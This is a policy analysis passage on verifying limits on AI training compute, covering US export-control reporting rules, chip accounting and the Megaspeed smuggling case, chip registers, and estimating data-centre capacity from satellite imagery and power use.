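In January 2025 the outgoing administration included reporting terms in its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets them out. Every February and August, an approved company had to report how many advanced chips of each type it, its parent and its subsidiaries had bought, transferred and installed, and how many they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit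 the records and the buildings. An outside assessor had to certify its security every year. Companies with the broadest form of approval also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one.

These terms come closer than any others to what a training limit would require. They would have shown where chips were and, by recording losses and resales, where they had gone. They also partly covered how chips were used, since approved companies needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside a list of allied countries. But read literally, they required a count of installed chips only for facilities in those allied countries. Elsewhere, including the places where the United States was most worried about diversion, companies would have given a breakdown of their total computing power, which is less useful for finding particular clusters.

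BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody found out how well the accounts would work in practice. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes most of the rule as gone. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that BIS also removed the validated end-user framework for data centres. American-owned companies in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, five countries with a high risk of diversion, can now receive chips without a licence if exporters file reports, which Gayed says are monthly.

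### The conditions on H200 sales to China

In January 2026 the United States offered a similar bargain to its main rival, China. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had by default refused licences to sell advanced AI chips there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's computing speed but more and faster memory.

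To qualify, the exporter must give BIS the following information and assurances:

- the chip's specifications, and how many have gone to commercial customers in the United States;
- evidence that sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of US sales of the same product, measured by total computing speed, and will not delay American orders;
- confirmation that the chips are not for military or weapons use;
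- the buyer's customer checks and physical security;
- a list of intended remote users who are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Russia, Iran or any of five other places;
- if the buyer rents out the chips, verification that it will not pass models trained on them to users whom the application does not name, unless BIS agrees.

The sales figures in an honest application would give BIS a partial count of the American market, broken down by product, which none of the laws on AI models provides. The list of remote users would give BIS information, particularly about Chinese users, that the abandoned cloud rules were meant to collect.

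Some of these statements are checked much more thoroughly than others. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale must confirm the chips' performance by testing a sample that it chooses itself. This is real verification, but performance is the fact that matters least for safety rules, since Nvidia's specifications are well known. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets the users' names from the exporter, who gets them from the buyer in China, and both want the sale to go through. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant statements by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require inspections in China.

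A paper record also cannot show whether a buyer has kept its promise about trained models. Someone can copy the weights out of a data centre over an ordinary network connection while the chips stay at the location given in the application.

### The duties side by side

| Measure | Who reports | What | To whom | Threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Developers; owners of clusters | Training runs and tests; location and power of clusters | US Commerce Department | 10^26 FLOP; 10^20 operations per second | No routine inspection |
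| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers that sell in the EU | Computation, training time, energy; no list of sites | European Commission | 10^25 FLOP | Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers | Safety framework, risks, incidents; no hardware | Public; Office of Emergency Services | 10^26 FLOP; $500 million revenue for the main duties | Attorney general; employees can report dangers |
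| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers | Safety framework, incidents; no hardware | Public; Department of Financial Services | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue | State officials |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large developers | Safety practices | Public; state authorities | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors, yearly |
| EU energy reporting (in force) | Data-centre operators | Location, owner, power and energy use | European database | 500 kilowatts | National authorities |
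| US cloud proposal (2024, not adopted) | American cloud companies | Foreign customers who train large models | US Commerce Department | Models that could aid cyberattacks | Mainly the provider itself |
| Validated end users (terms of 2025, never enforced) | Approved data-centre companies | Chips by type and facility, losses, resales | BIS | Approved companies only | US officials on site; outside security assessors |
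| H200 conditions (2026) | Exporters | Specifications, US sales, remote users | BIS | Chips below 21,000 TPP, sold to China or Macau | Laboratory for performance; BIS for the rest |

The measures that provide the best information about hardware have either lapsed or cover only one type of transaction. The general AI safety laws address hardware only indirectly, through the number of computing operations.

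### How far a government can rely on the reports

Reports take little time to file. BIS expected the H200 rule to bring about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 17 minutes per application, or 28.3 hours in total. That estimate covers filling in forms but not investigating customers. Companies can also report their plans, such as a training run due to start in six months, before there is anything for a satellite or an inspector to see.

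The accuracy of these reports depends on whoever fills them in. Someone who wants to hide a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP can report 0.9 × 10^26, or nothing, and under most of these laws officials would have no second figure to check against. Penalties, auditors and whistleblowers make this riskier, at least for a large company with many employees and publicly traded shares. They do much less to deter a government laboratory or a firm whose state approves of the secrecy.

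A regulator could catch some false statements by comparing reports from parties with different interests. Suppose a developer claims to have trained for 29 days on 100,000 H100s at a European site. At Colossus's ratio of power to chips, the site would have drawn 150 megawatts and used about 104 gigawatt-hours during the run. If the operator reported using only half that much energy for the whole year, the two reports would conflict. Some of the data for this comparison exist, but the developer's report goes to the AI Office and the operator's goes to the energy database, and neither law requires anyone to compare them. For a model trained in Texas and sold in Europe, there would be no European energy report to compare.

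Reports also leave out the companies that never file one. The law doesn't reach some of them because they are abroad or work only for the military. Others stay below the reporting threshold, perhaps by deliberately splitting a training run among several compute providers so that none has a customer large enough to report. This practice, called compute structuring, would be hard to detect unless providers sent their records to one place. Missing a few small developers may be tolerable when a government is enforcing a duty to test models, but to enforce a pause it would most need to know about the developers that don't report.

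Even accurate reports do little to reassure other countries, because governments seldom share them. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. California can pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but its law doesn't provide for sending them abroad. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, officials checking compliance in one country would have no access to the reports companies file in the other. The validated end-user scheme did involve assurances between governments and inspections abroad, but the host country opened its data centres to the United States without gaining the right to inspect American ones.

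## Counting chips, and what the smuggling cases showed

To notice that a company has hidden a cluster, officials need a count of chips that does not depend on what owners report. The supply chain can provide one, because a few factories make nearly all the leading AI chips. If officials knew how many chips had left those factories, they could subtract the ones they had located to find how many were unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors track uranium in much the same way.

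The method rests on one sum, which applies to any company that holds chips:

chips held now = chips held before + chips received − chips passed on − chips retired

If inspectors count fewer chips than the sum gives, some have left without a record. Inspectors can also use the sum to check one company's records against another's, because every chip a seller passes on should appear in a buyer's receipts.

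### From the factory to retirement

Records of AI chips are best at the start of the supply chain. A chip factory prints circuits on silicon wafers, and a packaging firm joins the finished chips to memory. Both firms know how many units they have delivered and to whom, because they invoice for them.

Nvidia and other chip designers sell their chips, often to companies that build servers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, designers record the revenue when they deliver the chips to this first buyer. Nvidia's accounts can therefore show a chip as sold while the company that will use it is still unknown.

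The server maker sells its servers to a compute provider, sometimes through a distributor. Each seller knows its own customer but may not know the customer's customer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* adds that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers. In early 2025, for example, Singapore's authorities knew that Dell and Super Micro servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, but Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that they were still investigating whether the servers had then gone to other countries.

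Chips are installed weeks or months after delivery. The data centre's operator has an inventory, but few governments have asked to see one since the American cluster reports ended. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically go out of use after three to six years. Their owner may then scrap, store or resell them, and an outsider could not tell from the owner's books whether a chip had been scrapped or secretly sold.

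The United States, which controls most exports of these chips, has therefore known much more about their production than about their use. In December 2024, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to know what happened to chips after sale.

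### Estimates of the world total

No government publishes a count, so the best public figures come from researchers who estimate chip numbers from financial data. For each quarter, Epoch AI takes Nvidia's revenue from data-centre products, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and then uses reported prices to estimate how many of each model Nvidia shipped. Small errors in price can change the estimate considerably. In a hypothetical quarter with $40 billion of revenue and a true price of $30,000 a chip, Nvidia would have shipped 1.33 million chips, but a price estimate 10% too low would give 1.48 million, an overcount of about 150,000.

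Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put it at around 20 million by May. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that the stock has doubled roughly every seven months since 2022, with a 90% range of six to eight months. If that pace continued, the stock was about twice the May figure by December.

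Epoch AI's count covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out the far smaller number of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It also leaves out unsold stock in manufacturers' warehouses, which a government checking compliance with a pause would want to know about.

Epoch AI divides the total among owners by combining company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the median, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the error range. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The records of five companies would therefore cover most of the stock. But if the total is 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 29% is 5.8 million,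 and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the large group it labels "Other".

Epoch AI lists rented chips under their owners, so most of the chips that train OpenAI's and Anthropic's models appear under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and other providers.

The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues is still the fullest published source on how computing power is divided among countries. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and the web for systems built from 2019 to early 2025, and found about 500. The United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though it covers the largest training runs better, with about half of the systems used for the top 25. Pilz and colleagues believe that the country shares are broadly representative. That is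 plausible for the American lead, which is very large, but with so much capacity missing, the Chinese share is only a rough estimate.

Estimates of how many chips China has bought are more certain for some models than for others. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese purchases of Nvidia's A100, before the United States restricted it in October 2022, at about 198,000. This is among its least certain figures, because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. Nvidia's later legal sales to China were of models designed for that market, so nearly every unit sold belongs in the Chinese total.

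### How much a small error can hide

An error of 1% would be excellent in most economic statistics. For enforcing a training limit it may be far too large. Suppose, as an illustration, that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and that a government's count is off by 1%:

20,000,000 × 0.01 = 200,000 H100-equivalents

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^19) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 15 days

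The missing chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks at 40% utilisation. Present estimates are nowhere near this accurate. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" group, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5%. Epoch found and published the error itself, but the episode shows how easily a count can gain or lose a million chips when nobody can check it against the physical objects.

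The problem also grows with the world's stock of chips, because a training limit is a fixed number of operations while a 1% counting error covers more chips each year. If the stock keeps doubling every seven months, it will be 3.3 times as large a year from now, and a 1% error will leave 660,000 H100-equivalents uncounted.

Missing chips threaten a training limit only if someone can use them together. A count may be off by 200,000 because thousands of small firms each failed to report a few dozen, and those scattered chips couldn't support a large training run. At Colossus's ratio of power to chips, 200,000 chips in one place would need 300 megawatts, which is difficult to conceal. A government can learn from the count that a hidden cluster is possible, but officials would have to find the cluster by other means.

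### What the seller and officials knew about Megaspeed

The best-documented test of chip accounting so far is the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based compute provider that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. US officials, Nvidia and journalists have all tried to establish how many chips it received and where they are.

Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023. At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Sellers could supply Megaspeed without a licence because it was a Singaporean company on paper. A US rule of November 2026 narrowed this gap.

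The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing signs of possible diversion, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel told lawmakers US authorities had already requested records relating to Megaspeed in late 2024.

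Nvidia's public statements over this period were more confident than its records justified. A June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites interviews in May and November 2025 in which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he had seen no evidence that chips were being diverted. Nvidia also told Bloomberg that November that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be.

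*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's own findings were different. The count Nvidia had given US officials of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. Nvidia named eight data-centre operators it had visited, but two said they held no Megaspeed equipment. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. McGuire attributes the continuing supply to other Nvidia customers.

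These findings come from press reports, and no court has tested them. If they are right, Nvidia, the company best placed to count the chips, lost track of 50,000 of them when its partners resold them. The later imports came to light through customs data that a foreign government had collected for its own purposes. Such data are useful because neither Nvidia nor its partners compile them, but a record that a chip arrived in Malaysia does not show whether it is still there.

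US officials had also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed had not explained the difference. Such a gap does not prove smuggling, because chips can be stored until a building or power connection is ready. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton's office cited a report that American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

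### The testimony and the charges

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang also defended Nvidia's compliance and denied having lied earlier, saying he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. Asked why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, he said that during inspections Megaspeed's staff had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look into some of the boxes.

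Senators repeatedly pressed Huang for the number of chips that Megaspeed had received. McGuire considers this number the most important thing for the hearings to establish, and found Huang's answers evasive. Huang said that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. Whether or not that is a good defence, Nvidia's records do not cover its customers' sales.

Five days later prosecutors made their most definite allegation yet, accusing Shuwei Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company, of conspiring with two men to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The two men, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, were affiliated with the server maker Super Micro and had faced charges since March in a case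 involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia technology. The indictment describes Megaspeed as a company that "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services" while also helping to divert chips (Gulf News, *Nvidia chip diversion*, 2026). Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived people who came to check inventories.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is a fugitive, and Shao is believed to be in China. A fourth man, a broker, pleaded guilty in October. The indictment does not charge Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing and calls its business "legitimate and lawful" (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they are still investigating the company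 and six other people.

How many chips Megaspeed diverted, if any, is still not public, though investigators may know more than they have disclosed. The dollar figures in the case don't give a reliable count, because prices vary widely between models and servers contain more than AI chips. $2.5 billion would correspond to about 56,000 chips at roughly $45,000 each, the value implied by the Malaysian import records, or to more if many were older and cheaper.

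More than two years after Commerce opened its inquiry, the public record still contains no total for what was diverted, even though investigators had access to the seller's records and help from a friendly government. An investigation this slow can punish diversion and perhaps deter it, but it could not stop a training run that lasts a few months.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Other researchers have tried to estimate the total number of chips smuggled into China, not just one company's share. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. They combined public evidence with a probabilistic model, which gives each unknown quantity a range of values and calculates the resulting spread of totals.

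Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, based mainly on indictments and journalism, is somewhat higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, but each group's median falls well within the others' ranges. This agreement provides limited reassurance because the groups rely on similar public evidence and would share its gaps. That evidence comes from schemes that prosecutors and reporters have discovered, so every estimate needs an assumption about how many remain undiscovered. By November 2026, the Department of Justice had counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the present administration, involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, but the number of prosecutions depends on investigators' effort as well as on the amount of smuggling.

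Epoch AI's estimate covers only chips that entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. This distinction matters less for safety rules than for export controls, because a model is equally dangerous whether the chips that trained it were bought, rented or smuggled.

One way to compare all these quantities is by the time each would take to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The table assumes that every chip is an H100, that all of them work together and that utilisation is 40%, so it gives a sense of scale and no more:

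| Quantity | Chips | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist's low estimate for 2024 | 10,000 | 289 days |
| Shortfall in Nvidia's count for Megaspeed | 50,000 | 58 days |
| Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 | 140,000 | 21 days |
| 1% of a world stock of 20 million | 200,000 | 15 days |
| Epoch AI's bookkeeping error | 1,000,000 | 3 days |

If the low estimate is right, smuggling in 2024 hardly affected anyone's ability to train a leading model. The median estimate is enough chips for a large training run, if one buyer had collected them all. But the median is only 0.7% of a world stock of 20 million chips, which is smaller than the error in that total, so nobody could discover smuggling on this scale by subtracting known chips from the total.

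### A register of chips

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, CNAS, 2023) proposed following each chip instead of estimating the total. Governments could do this with a chip register, an official record of who holds each AI chip and where, updated at each transfer. In outline, the manufacturer would enter a chip's serial number and first buyer. The seller and the buyer would both confirm each later sale, so that neither could hide it alone. The owner would add the site where it installed the chip and, years later, evidence that it had destroyed the chip. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would have to account for it.

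Inspectors could test the entries by sampling. If a share *f* of a company's registered chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a tenth of the chips are missing, checking a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of revealing it. If 1% are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. A site with 100,000 chips requires hardly more checks than one with 5,000. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 chips, and each firm in a network could lose that many with a fair chance of going undetected if inspectors checked a smaller sample. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the chips themselves and can confirm that each one is genuine and has the right serial number. The alleged deception of inventory checks in the Super Micro case is a reason not to take this for granted.

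New chips are much easier to register than those already sold. They all come from a few places, and a government can make registration a condition of sale. For chips already sold, officials would first have to find the owners, and an owner with something to hide would have no reason to come forward.

The faster the stock of chips grows, the sooner a register of new chips will cover most of it. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year and the register includes every new chip from its first day, it will cover about 70% of the world's computing capacity after one year and 91% after two. At 2.7-fold, the low end of the 90% range for growth, it will cover 86% after two years. Old chips also wear out or become too expensive to run, but most of the original 20 million unregistered H100-equivalents might still be working after two years, and a fixed training limit would be as easy to break with them as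 before. A register of new chips limits how fast the hidden stock can grow, but only retirement or a search for the old chips can reduce it.

An American register would also miss some new chips, including Huawei's. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But Nvidia makes so many chips that even a few per cent of its output can mean hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents a year. To cover Huawei's chips, China would have to keep its own register and let others check it.

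*Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, a policy analysis written during the Biden administration, judged registration one of the most likely next steps in enforcing American export controls. In the Megaspeed case, a register would have helped most with the resales. Nvidia's hardware partners would have entered their own sales, so the government would have had records of the missing 50,000 chips without asking Nvidia. Deliveries after June 2025 would also have appeared, under the names of the companies that made them. A register would have helped less with chips that moved after Megaspeed received them, because a company willing to mislead inspectors could also enter a false address. To catch that, officials would need to visit the site or use location verification. The Chip Security Act, which deals with location verification, is now part of the House's annual defence bill, according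 to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

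## What satellites and power use reveal from outside

A large cluster is hard to hide from satellites, even if its owner enters a false address in a chip register, because much of its cooling equipment usually stands outdoors or on the roof. Anyone can buy satellite pictures, which cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A government can therefore watch a site in another country without asking permission, though it is harder to estimate from the pictures how many chips the site holds.

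### Recognising an AI data centre

From above, the main hall of a data centre can look like a large, flat-roofed warehouse. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish it: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show cleared land and new buildings, but an analyst needs pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less to count the fans. The features also vary from place to place. Chinese substations are often indoors, and Amazon's standard data centre, which can house tens of thousands of chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside.

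Epoch AI's searches usually start with a lead such as a company announcement or a news story. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's analysts looked through pictures of Madison County, saw freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A secret site would offer fewer such leads.

Permits provide some details that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list the number and power of the generators, the owner and the number of buildings planned. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but at the largest sites it increasingly falls short. In many countries, local authorities don't publish these documents online.

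An electricity company can recognise a data centre by its heavy, steady demand, since most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings and some factories follow the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts. An outside government would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own power plant may not appear in grid records.

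Heat mainly helps show whether a finished building is running. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, advertises them in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* as a way to detect when a site starts up, but gives no error rate there. Epoch AI also uses indirect signs, including water vapour above cooling towers, cars parked outside, and coloured smears over the fans. The smears appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, and the spinning blades move in between.

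### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. Two formulas then lead from the roof to the chips:

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and network)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI sets the second overhead at 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts.

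Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They left out the north zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. The cooling equipment on the four finished buildings in the other zones implied 286 megawatts of IT power. With intermediate figures from the database entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the rest of the calculation runs roughly as follows:

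286 MW × 0.76 of the racks in use = 217 MW

217 MW − 47 MW for a building not yet running = 170 MW

170 MW ÷ 1.5 kW per chip, with its share of the server and network = 113,000 chips

113,000 Huawei chips = 81,000 H100-equivalents

About 105,000 of the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Cottier and Bye rate at 0.76 of an H100 (the match with the rack figure is a coincidence). The others are an older, slower model. Each step could be wrong:

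| Assumption | Basis | H100-equivalents if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling equipment implies 286 MW | Epoch AI's model, within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time | 58,000 to 113,000 at that margin |
| 76% of the racks are in use | Reported rate for the whole surrounding district | 107,000 if all are |
| The newest of the three running buildings is fully equipped | Finished exterior and moving fans in August 2026 | 41,000 if it is empty |
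| The chips are Huawei's | Huawei's sales, with four months from sale to use | About 200,000 if they are like those at Colossus 2 |
| A 910C equals 0.76 of an H100 | Huawei's own disclosures | Changes in proportion |

Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The figure for Colossus 2's chips is outside that range, so the range evidently assumes that the chips are Huawei's. That assumption is safe for Huawei's own flagship site but would be less safe for a rented building with an unknown tenant. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of IT power supports about 1,180 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, 790 at Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses Amazon's own chips, and 480 at Horinger.

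Even so, the estimate is precise enough for some purposes. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days. The run would take 80 days with the lowest estimate of the number of chips and 20 with the highest. All three times are within the usual length of a leading training run, so inspectors checking compliance with a 10^26 FLOP limit would want to visit Horinger.

### How the estimates compare with known sites

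Epoch AI's data-centre project covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the project covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

Sites missing from Epoch AI's database are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly limits the database to those that opened in 2024 or later. It acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing and that together they could be significant.

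Epoch AI could check its estimates against better evidence at a few sites. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. The estimate for a second site with a known cooling capacity was almost as close. Where Epoch AI had only a rougher reference, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger. An estimate based only on product specifications could be wrong by a factor of two.

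Comparing several sources helps analysts catch mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of each building's power ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error of the same kind would have been harder to notice.

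Satellite pictures can also show whether a company is building what it announced. FAS compared pictures of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and of Colossus in Memphis with official statements, and found inconsistencies at both sites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that such pictures were of limited use because the number, type and power consumption of the chips are hard to determine from them. FAS accepts that nobody can see the chips, but defends the pictures as a check on construction and a source of broad capacity estimates. The fourfold range at Horinger is consistent with both positions.

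### How much of China is on the map

Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are American, although it accepts smaller ones abroad to balance its coverage. Cottier and Bye also searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's campus at Wuhu and a site at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the Ulanqab site holds 123,000 H100-equivalents, also as 910C chips. Together, Horinger and Ulanqab would have about 267,000 of these chips, or 29% of the 907,000 that Epoch AI thinks Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. That is good coverage of Huawei's main AI chip from two sites, but it does not help to locate the Nvidia chips that were legally imported or smuggled into China.

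*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) is a wider survey from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. It counts more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. It also reports that other published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. The count includes data centres of every kind, so most of the 24 gigawatts may be unrelated to AI. High vacancy rates make it risky to infer the number of chips from the buildings. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in under 12 months, so a year-old map could miss a site larger than Horinger was in mid-2026.

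### Whether a secret site could stay hidden

A state breaking an agreement would try to hide its data centres, unlike the owners of the sites described so far. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips if it could get them. The chips do not look distinctive, and although some of the newest need liquid cooling, others may continue to work with air cooling. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable because few companies make them and a developer might link several hidden sites.

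Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

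A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit into about 2,000 square metres, so its cooling towers would look out of place. The smallest sites would fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts if nobody is concealing them. They rely on one test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones. They warn that a single study cannot establish the smallest size anyone could detect. A government searching a whole country would also need to know how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centres.

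The two papers disagree less about size than they seem to, because 5,000 H100s need only about 5 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten trust satellites only from about 10. How much a site below that level matters depends on the training limit governments want to enforce. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a site just under 10 megawatts could hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it would need eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only 24 days to reach 10^25 and less than three days to reach 10^24, the limit that MIRI's governance team proposes. Satellites can therefore help a good deal in enforcing the highest of these limits on single sites, but very little in enforcing the lowest. As chips become more efficient, more computing power will fit under 10 megawatts.

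Even larger sites may go undetected if their operators deliberately hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider an ordinary-looking industrial building the easiest place to hide a data center, because trucks and workers attract no attention there. They rank a mine or excavated cavity with its own power supply second.

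They judge the seabed much harder to use, though not because of the heat. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and the sea would cool it well. At about 35 metres, the depth of today's commercial units, a current faster than 0.17 metres per second would spread the heat enough to keep surface warming below 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake, the surface might warm by 0.7 °C or more, which could reveal the site.

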